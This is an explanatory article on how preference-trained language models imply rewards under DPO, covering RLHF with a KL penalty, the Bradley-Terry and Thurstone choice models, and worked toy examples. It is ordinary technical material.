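# Implicit Rewards in Preference-Trained Language Models and the Bradley-Terry Assumption

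## What are preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty?

A preference-trained language model is trained on comparisons between responses. Developers collect two responses to each of many prompts, record which is better, and raise the model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate network to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring network.

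"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that the trained model's own probabilities define a score for every response. The proof assumes that people choose between two options according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Whether a preference-trained model contains a hidden reward model depends on how well that assumption fits and on what "reward model" means.

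### Responses, probabilities and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

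The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.18. Real responses are much longer, and 200 tokens at 0.7 each give about 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and mostly compare two models' probabilities for the same response. The ratio can be an ordinary number like 2 or 0.5 even when both probabilities are tiny.

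The letter π and the word "policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Here the prompt is the situation and a complete response is the action. Calling a language model a policy means viewing the same model as something that chooses responses, so that we can ask how good its choices are.

### Preference pairs

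A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It doesn't record how much better the chosen response is, or whether either response is good.

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses are sampled from the model that training starts from, and a person picks one. Much current data is produced differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two methods. For some of the chat model's data, the team collected four responses per prompt from a pool of models, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Exactly two of the four came from weaker models, because otherwise the pairs often had little contrast. For the reasoning model, the team skipped grading and took the chosen response from Qwen3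 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

Each label in the reasoning data records which model wrote the response, rather than anyone's preference. That is presumably a decent proxy for quality on most prompts, but the difference affects what a reward inferred from the pairs could represent.

### RLHF: a reward model, then a policy

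RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good example responses. This step uses no preference data. The two main stages follow.

Developers can fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs. This model is typically a copy of the SFT model with one linear layer added on top, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y instead of next-token probabilities. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, using the Bradley-Terry model to convert the difference in scores into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. The trained model is a separate network that can score any response, from any source.

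The policy stage starts from the SFT model again and trains it to produce responses that score well, with a charge for moving away from where it began. The fixed starting point is the reference model, π_ref. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt it is

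KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

that is, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the responses that the trained policy would give. (The objective then averages over prompts too.) It is zero when the two models agree and grows without limit as the policy moves weight onto responses that the reference model considers nearly impossible. The number β sets the price.

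A toy example shows the trade-off for one prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so B is best, though A is the most likely under the reference model. The example uses β = 1 and assumes for now that the reward model matches the true rewards exactly. The table compares three policies, with a column for β = 0.1 to show the effect of a weaker penalty.

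| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the reference) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 0, 1, 0 (always B) | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.88 |

At β = 1, a policy that always answers B scores lower than the unchanged reference policy, and one that shifts modestly towards B scores higher than both. At β = 0.1, always answering B scores highest of the three.

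If developers knew the true rewards and didn't care about variety, they would want B every time, and the penalty would only prevent that. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A learned reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy will drift toward responses whose scores mean little. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. True rewards, if they exist, are never observed, so developers have only the choices and not numbers like the 1, 2 and 0 in the toy case.

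Text consists of discrete tokens, so one can't optimise this objective by simply differentiating through the sampling step. The usual approach is reinforcement learning, and for years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy may change in one update. PPO requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The policy also has to generate fresh responses throughout training.

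### Training on the pairs directly

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the reference model but no separate reward model. It gives each response an implicit reward, β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to response y given prompt x. The loss is the one used to fit an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Training is therefore a classification problem in which the chosen response should get a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The policy doesn't need to generate anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO-based RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

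Open models now use DPO well above that size, usually as one stage among several. The Olmo 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs in the DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO more to improve the models' capabilities than their manners. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces made their reasoning model worse, but the same traces were useful when each was paired with a bad response. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 74.4% after SFT to 86.6% after DPO and 93.4% after reinforcement learning. However, the model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 in the DPO stage.

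Their loss also differs from the original in that it divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, with β = 5. For a 500-token response, this gives the whole log-ratio a weight of 0.01, so β values from different reports can't be compared without checking the formulas. The quantity being trained is a per-token average, which is not quite the implicit reward defined above.

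The position of DPO in the training sequence varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows open models through their training stages, lists OLMo 2 7B with DPO before reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 8B with DPO after it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) distinguishes offline DPO, the original method with a fixed dataset, from online DPO, which keeps the dataset's prompts but replaces its responses with new ones that a judge labels during training. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with offline and then online DPO, and the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO only. An implicit reward is always relative to a reference model, so its meaning depends on which checkpoint is the reference. For example, if the reference is an SFT model, the log-ratio of a finished Olmo 3 model mixes the effect of DPO with that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

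That later stage looks less and less like the RLHF described above. Ettinger and colleagues took rewards from programs that check answers and from language models acting as judges. They also removed the KL penalty, and they call removing it common practice. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, did much the same with a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD hardware. After a DPO stage that used preference pairs from Olmo 3, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow checkable instructions. The rewards came from deterministic checkers instead of a learned reward model, and there was no KL penalty or reference model. In recipes like these, only the DPO stage still uses preference pairs and a reference model. It is hard to say whether the same holds for the leading closed models, since their developers don't publish their training methods.

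### What "hidden reward model" could mean

People who say that a preference-trained model contains a reward model may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The weakest claim is that a reward can be calculated from the model's probabilities, which is plainly true. Suppose that training on the toy case above produced a policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, B and C. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are log(0.4/0.5), log(0.5/0.3) and log(0.1/0.2), or about −0.22, 0.51 and −0.69. Their order matches that of the true rewards, although the gaps do not. But the same calculation works for any two language models that give every response some probability, including two that were never trained on preference data. Calling the result a "reward" therefore needs a justification, which the DPO derivation provides.

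A stronger claim is that the implicit reward will usually rank two new responses to a new prompt as the raters would have. This has to be tested empirically, because a policy, like any classifier, could order every training pair correctly and still do badly on new ones. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, classes DPO as a "model-free" method, meaning one that does without a reward model, and considers such methods harder to reuse on other tasks than a trained reward model. This seems to conflict with the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The two are compatible if Rafailov and colleagues are read as saying that the reward exists and Wu as doubting that it transfers to other tasks.

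Another claim is that the network represents reward internally, meaning that some pattern in its activations stands for how good a response is, and the model uses that pattern to produce its responses. Rafailov and colleagues write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward", but their proof concerns the network's output probabilities and would hold whatever happened inside it. Similarly, economists can assign a utility function to a shopper whose purchases are consistent, and the function can predict the next purchase very well even if the shopper has no list of utilities in their head. To show that a language model represents reward internally, researchers would have to find the pattern in the activations, then change it and see whether the responses change too.

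## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about choices?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength, s. The probability that a person prefers option i to option j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i ≻ j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An option three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Reward models use the logarithms of the strengths, called scores. Putting s_i = exp(r_i), where r_i can be any real number, and dividing top and bottom by s_i gives

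P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the sigmoid, or logistic, function, which turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.73, and a difference of 2 into 0.88. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring i to j equal r_i − r_j. In the toy case above, where responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, raters who followed the model would prefer B to A 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. They would therefore pick the worst response, C, over the best, B, in about one comparison out of eight.

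The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it, including some from playground games. The two derivations below come from psychology. One starts from a rule Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 about how choices from large and small sets of options should relate. The other starts from Louis Thurstone's 1927 idea that a person's judgement is noisy.

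### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom covers choices from sets of any size. Let T be a set of options, S a smaller set inside it, and a an option in S. In the form that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give it, the axiom is

p(a, T) = p(a, S) × p(S, T)

where p(a, T) is the probability of choosing a when all of T is on offer, and p(S, T) is the probability that the choice from T falls somewhere in S. Choosing a directly is as likely as first narrowing the field to S and then choosing a from S. An equivalent statement is that the odds of a against b stay the same whatever else is on offer.

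The Bradley-Terry model follows from this axiom. Let T be the set of all options, and define the strength of option i as its probability of being chosen from T, so that s_i = p(i, T). If S contains only i and j, then p(S, T) = s_i + s_j. The axiom becomes s_i = P(i ≻ j) × (s_i + s_j), which rearranges to P(i ≻ j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j). For example, if people choosing among three responses pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, then people who see only A and B should pick A with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

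For larger sets, the same reasoning gives p(i, S) = exp(r_i) / Σ_k exp(r_k), where the sum runs over the options in S. This is the softmax function, which language models also use to turn token scores into probabilities. Luce proved that choices have this form exactly when they satisfy his axiom and a positivity condition, which requires that each option in a pair has some chance of being chosen. Under positivity, even a page of gibberish must sometimes beat a good answer. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that without positivity, the axiom describes someone who keeps only the options tied for best in a consistent ranking, then chooses among them by Luce's formula.

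Looking back in 1977, Luce thought the axiom's greatest strength might be as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard of coherent choice that people may or may not meet.

### Hidden scores with noise

A person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different days won't always prefer the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone began from this inconsistency. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, that this impression fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. In symbols, the impression of option i is u_i + ε_i, where u_i is the fixed typical value and ε_i is noise, and the person prefers i to j when u_i + ε_i > u_j + ε_j.

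Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. If the noise terms are independent with a standard deviation of 1, then P(i ≻ j) = Φ((u_i − u_j)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The same setup gives Bradley-Terry if the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has one peak, a longer tail on the right, and P(ε < x) = exp(−e^{−x}).

To see why, write s_i = exp(u_i). The impression of j is below x with probability exp(−s_j e^{−x}), and the impression of i has density s_i e^{−x} exp(−s_i e^{−x}) at x. The person prefers i if j's impression falls below whatever value i's takes, so

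P(i ≻ j) = ∫ s_i e^{−x} exp(−s_i e^{−x}) × exp(−s_j e^{−x}) dx = ∫ s_i e^{−x} exp(−(s_i + s_j) e^{−x}) dx

If the leading factor were s_i + s_j instead of s_i, the integrand would be a Gumbel density and the integral would equal 1. The integral is therefore s_i / (s_i + s_j). The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so people often say that Bradley-Terry differs from Thurstone in assuming logistic rather than normal noise.

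Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 explanation for why people's judgements might have Gumbel noise. It assumes that an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, its distribution approaches a normal curve, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, the distribution approaches a Gumbel or one of two related distributions, all of which lead to Bradley-Terry. On this account, a reader who judges a response by its most striking feature should follow Bradley-Terry, while one who averages over features should follow Thurstone. This is a possible origin for the noise, but not evidence about how raters actually read.

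Comparisons between two options can't show whether the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that some other noise distributions give exactly the same pair probabilities. The Gumbel becomes the only distribution that fits Luce's axiom when people also choose among three options at a time. So even a perfect fit to preference pairs would show only that the difference between the two options' noise follows a logistic distribution.

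Like Bradley-Terry, the simplest version of Thurstone's model assumes that impressions of every option fluctuate by the same amount. Thurstone warned against assuming this without an experiment. The assumption seems doubtful for language models, because raters are surely less consistent about poems than about arithmetic. A reward model can allow for this only by shrinking the gaps between the scores of poems. A small gap might then mean either that two poems are about equally good or that raters find poems hard to judge.

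### What follows for chains of comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response to a prompt has a single score and that choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores. These assumptions strongly restrict the probabilities. Ten responses form 45 pairs, whose preference probabilities could in principle be 45 unrelated numbers. Bradley-Terry produces all of them from nine scores, because adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one score can be fixed at zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, in general, the model produces n(n−1)/2 probabilities from n − 1 free parameters.

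A chain of comparisons shows the restrictions. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.80 and B beats C with probability 0.75, or odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. Log-odds are score differences, and these differences add along the chain, so the odds multiply. A must therefore beat C at odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92.

The whole model follows from this odds-product rule. If odds always multiply along chains, we can pick any option C, set its score to zero, and define every other option's score as its log-odds against C. The log-odds of A against B are then r_A − r_B, which is Bradley-Terry. The statistician I. J. Good derived the model this way in 1955. Equivalently, a run of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be exactly as probable as one in which all three results are reversed. With the numbers above, both have probability 0.046.

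A weaker requirement, strong stochastic transitivity, holds for every model in which the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their scores, whatever the noise. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. Cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, violate this requirement, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The table shows how tightly each assumption constrains the probability that A beats C in the example. The figure for exponential noise uses a formula Yellott gives for a 1969 model.

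| Assumption | Probability that A beats C |
| --- | --- |
| Strong stochastic transitivity alone | at least 0.80 |
| Exponential noise | 0.90 |
| Gumbel noise (Bradley-Terry) | 0.92 |
| Normal noise (Thurstone) | 0.94 |

Distinguishing 0.92 from 0.94 would take a few thousand judgements of the same two responses, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Their predicted odds differ widely for lopsided comparisons. If A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.99, Bradley-Terry gives C about one chance in 9,800 of beating A, while normal noise gives it about one in 600,000. Real raters sometimes misread or click the wrong button, so both figures are probably far too small.

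Most preference datasets offer little chance to check these assumptions. If each prompt has only two responses, there is no chain of comparisons, and Bradley-Terry can match any preference probability with a suitable gap between the two scores. The only restrictions then come from using one network to score the responses to every prompt.

### Near-duplicate options

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom came from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener choosing between the quartet and one recording of the symphony picks each half the time. Adding the second recording of the symphony should hardly affect how often the listener picks Debussy. But if the listener likes both conductors equally, all three recordings have the same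 strength, and Luce's axiom implies that the probability of choosing Debussy falls from a half to a third. Economists usually call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

Luce's axiom handles duplicates correctly if every option has the same number of them. In an example from Yellott, someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should choose coffee as often when there are five identical cups of each as when there is one, and the axiom implies this. Yellott also proved that, among models with independent noise of the same kind for every option, only those with Gumbel noise keep the choice probabilities unchanged under such duplication. The axiom makes poor predictions when one option has a near-copy and its rivals have none.

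Debreu's objection doesn't apply directly to data made of pairs, because nobody adds a third option. Bradley-Terry could describe every two-way choice correctly even if Luce's axiom failed for every larger set. But some preference pairs come from larger sets. In part of the Olmo 3 data described above, the chosen response was the best of four, so whether a response was chosen depended on the other three.

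A version of the problem also arises when raters only compare pairs. Let A be a good response, A′ the same response with one misspelled word, and B a different response of about the same quality. Nearly every rater will prefer A to A′, say 98%. Suppose raters split evenly between A′ and B. Bradley-Terry then implies that 98% prefer A to B, and strong stochastic transitivity implies at least 98%. This is hard to believe, since one misspelling shouldn't settle a choice between two quite different answers.

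The independent noise assumption fails here. A and A′ share almost all their text, so a rater who happens to like one on a given day will like the other too. The shared part of the noise cancels when the rater compares them, but not when the rater compares either with B. Score gaps in the Bradley-Terry model measure how consistently people choose, and people can choose very consistently between near-copies even when the difference is trivial. How much this matters for language models depends on how often their training pairs are near-copies. Such pairs may be fairly common when both responses to a short factual question come from the same model.

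### From choices to a loss

To train a reward model, developers replace the separate scores with a function r(x, y) of the prompt and response. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r is then σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). The usual method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is maximum likelihood: find the function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent given the scores, their joint probability is a product. Taking logarithms, averaging over the dataset D and changing the sign gives the loss to minimise:

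L(r) = −E_D [log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))]

This is the cross-entropy loss of a binary classifier that predicts which of two responses the rater chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap (the chosen response's score minus the other's) has size 1 − σ(gap). That is 0.88 for a pair the model orders wrongly by 2 and 0.12 for a pair it orders correctly by 2, so the wrongly ordered pair has more effect on the scores.

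If 100 raters judge the same pair and 80 prefer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.8, a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. With a single judgement per pair, as is common, the observed frequency is 0 or 1, so widening the gap always lowers the loss on that pair. The network learns moderate gaps only to the extent that similar pairs have conflicting labels or something else, such as early stopping, limits the gaps. In chess ratings, by contrast, each player has a separate score and plays many games, but a reward model can score responses that nobody has compared.

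How much the sigmoid's exact shape matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. They propose training an ordinary binary classifier as an alternative and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups, covering six language models and two datasets. Their argument works well if the reward model is only used to pick the best of several responses, but less well for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. For instance, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

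Developers can also minimise the loss on labels that don't come from anyone's choice, like those in the Olmo 3 reasoning data. Minimising it still trains the network to separate the two kinds of response, but there is no rater whose noise could follow a Gumbel or normal distribution. Even for human labels, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating Bradley-Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

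### Labels from many people

Preference data usually combine labels from many raters, and the loss doesn't depend on who gave which label. A preference probability of 0.8 for A over B could describe one person who chooses A four times out of five, or a group in which 80% always choose A and 20% always choose B. Fitting one reward function to the pooled labels treats these cases alike and assumes that the choices of a randomly drawn rater follow the Bradley-Terry model.

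That assumption holds if raters share the same scores and differ only in their noise. It generally fails if raters each follow Bradley-Terry but have different scores, because the average of their sigmoids usually can't be written as a sigmoid of differences in a single set of scores. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that give each group of raters its own scores, which they note are notoriously difficult to analyse.

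In 1927, Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the scale's definition for a single observer, but as an assumption for a group. He thought this assumption was safe for judgments of handwriting as long as the group was "not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Bradley-Terry needs a similar condition. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which proposes reward models that predict a distribution of quality for each response, Bradley-Terry corresponds to a distribution with one peak and a fixed shape. A response that half the raters love and half hate would need a distribution with two peaks.

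## How does a trained language model imply a reward?

For any reward function, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the policy. DPO uses this expression to train a policy with the loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is a sum over responses:

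J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Rafailov and colleagues find the maximum by rewriting this sum as a KL divergence. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Their total is called the partition function:

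Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the denominator with Z(x) · π*(y | x) and separating out the logarithm of Z(x) leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can reach.

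In the toy case, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which sum to Z ≈ 3.78. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy π*, about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), whose objective value is log 3.78, or about 1.33. The modest shift towards B in the earlier table, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), scored 1.30. The gap of about 0.03 is exactly its KL divergence from π*. Always answering B scores 0.53 below the maximum.

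*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus β times the log-ratio must be the same for every response. With β = 1, subtracting the log-ratios of A, B and C (−0.33, 0.67 and −1.33) from their rewards (1, 2 and 0) gives 1.33 each time.

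The table repeats the calculation for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| β | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C | β log Z | Implicit rewards of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 1.12 | −0.12, 0.88, −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 1.33 | −0.33, 0.67, −1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.9999, almost 0 | 1.88 | −0.88, 0.12, −1.88 |

A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, and a weak one lets it put nearly all its probability on B. The size of the rewards also affects the policy, even when their ranking stays the same. At β = 1, raising B's reward from 2 to 4 would increase the optimal policy's probability of choosing B from 59% to 91%.

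The formula requires Z(x) to be finite and the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability. Language models meet the second requirement in principle, though many responses are so improbable that the policy will never produce them in practice. The formula also allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions.

π* is hard to calculate from the formula because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of 200 tokens. RLHF therefore approximates π* by reinforcement learning.

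### Where the formula came from

The closed-form optimum is older than language-model training. Rafailov and colleagues say it is straightforward to derive from prior work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on controlling robots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also credits the 2007 paper.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derived a version for systems that move through a series of states, such as a set of blocks that a planner wants to stack. The "free dynamics" are the probabilities of different sequences of states when nobody intervenes. The planner incurs a cost for passing through bad states and a KL penalty for departing from the free dynamics. The best plan gives each sequence its free probability multiplied by exp(−cost) and divided by Z, and the lowest achievable total cost is −log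 Z. In language-model training, the reference model corresponds to the free dynamics, and a response's negative reward corresponds to the cost. Kappen and colleagues describe the minimisation result as well known and credit the class of problems to Emanuel Todorov.

This work belongs to an approach called control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a problem in probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) attaches to each action a yes-or-no variable for whether the action was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). Rewards must therefore be zero or negative, since a probability can't exceed 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a "yes" is its prior probability times exp(reward), divided by a constant. Levine uses a uniform prior for simplicity. Using the reference model as the prior instead, and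 dividing the reward by β, gives π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this reading to language models a year before DPO. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. For example, the reference model gives odds of 3 to 5 for B over A, and B's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, to give posterior odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of B.

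They argue that the KL penalty therefore does more than guard against bad reward models, because even with a perfect reward we might want variety and meaningful uncertainty from a language model. Their reading also lets us separate cases where developers choose the wrong target distribution from cases where the training algorithm fails to reach it.

The algebra behind the Bayesian reading is exact, but "evidence" is partly a figure of speech. Developers set the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in ordinary inference the data determine it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings and doesn't explain why reward in some RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

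### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward of π*, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. In the toy case with β = 1, the second term is log Z = 1.33. Subtracting it from the true rewards 1, 2 and 0 gives the implicit rewards −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33.

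A Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

P(y_c ≻ y_r) = σ(β log [π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

This expression gives the probability of a rater's choice without using the reward function or Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy in training, π, and fit it by maximum likelihood. Writing r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward of π, the DPO loss is

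L_DPO(π) = −E_D [log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r))]

To calculate the loss, developers need four log-probabilities for each preference pair, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes only a few lines and returns the implicit rewards along with the loss. A similar loss works for rankings of more than two responses because the same term cancels.

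In the toy case, this recovers the optimal policy without anyone supplying the rewards. With unlimited comparisons from raters who follow Bradley-Terry, the loss is lowest when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1 and C's by 2. At β = 1, the ratio of B's probability to its reference probability must then be e times the same ratio for A and e² times that for C. Because the probabilities must also sum to 1, the only policy that fits is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

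With β = 0.1, the same comparisons would produce a policy that almost always answers B. The preference data determine the gaps between rewards, and β determines how far the policy must move to produce those gaps. Developers can't work out which β to use from the comparisons.

*From Approximation to Emergence* rewrites the difference in implicit rewards between the chosen and rejected responses as β times the change in their log-odds from the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, even when the reference model already gives the chosen response a much higher probability. The loss on a pair falls below 0.69 only if the policy gives the chosen response higher odds over the rejected one than the reference model does.

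### What a training step does

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the negative of its gradient. The gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β E_D [σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) · (∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x))]

(Anyone checking this against the appendix of the DPO paper will find the chosen and rejected responses swapped inside the sigmoid. The formula in the paper's main text is correct.)

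The difference in the last brackets gives the direction of the update, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so the chosen response's probability doesn't have to rise.

The sigmoid factor is the same weight as in reward-model training, 1 − σ(gap), but the gap is now between implicit rewards. It equals the probability that a rater would choose the rejected response if the implicit rewards were the true ones, and it is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, because its probabilities are fixed.

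Without the weight, a training step would push just as hard on a pair that the policy already separates by a large margin as on any other pair, and the rejected response's log-probability could fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the language model to degenerate. The weight weakens the push as the margin grows, but never reduces it to zero.

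β appears both in front of the expectation and inside the weight. The β in front scales every update equally. It probably matters little in the original experiments, because their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The β inside the weight sets how far the policy must move before a pair stops contributing much. At β = 0.1, the default in those experiments, the weight falls to 0.12 only when the log-ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 20. The policy must then have multiplied the odds of chosen to rejected by about 485 million. For two 200-token responses this is less extreme than it sounds. It takes an average change of about 5% in each token's probability, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one.

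### One reward from each class

An implicit reward has to come from a policy whose probabilities sum to 1, but Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that this constraint doesn't limit the preferences it can express. They put two reward functions in the same class if the functions differ only by a prompt-level shift, an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same class give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, so neither preference pairs nor the RLHF objective can distinguish between them.

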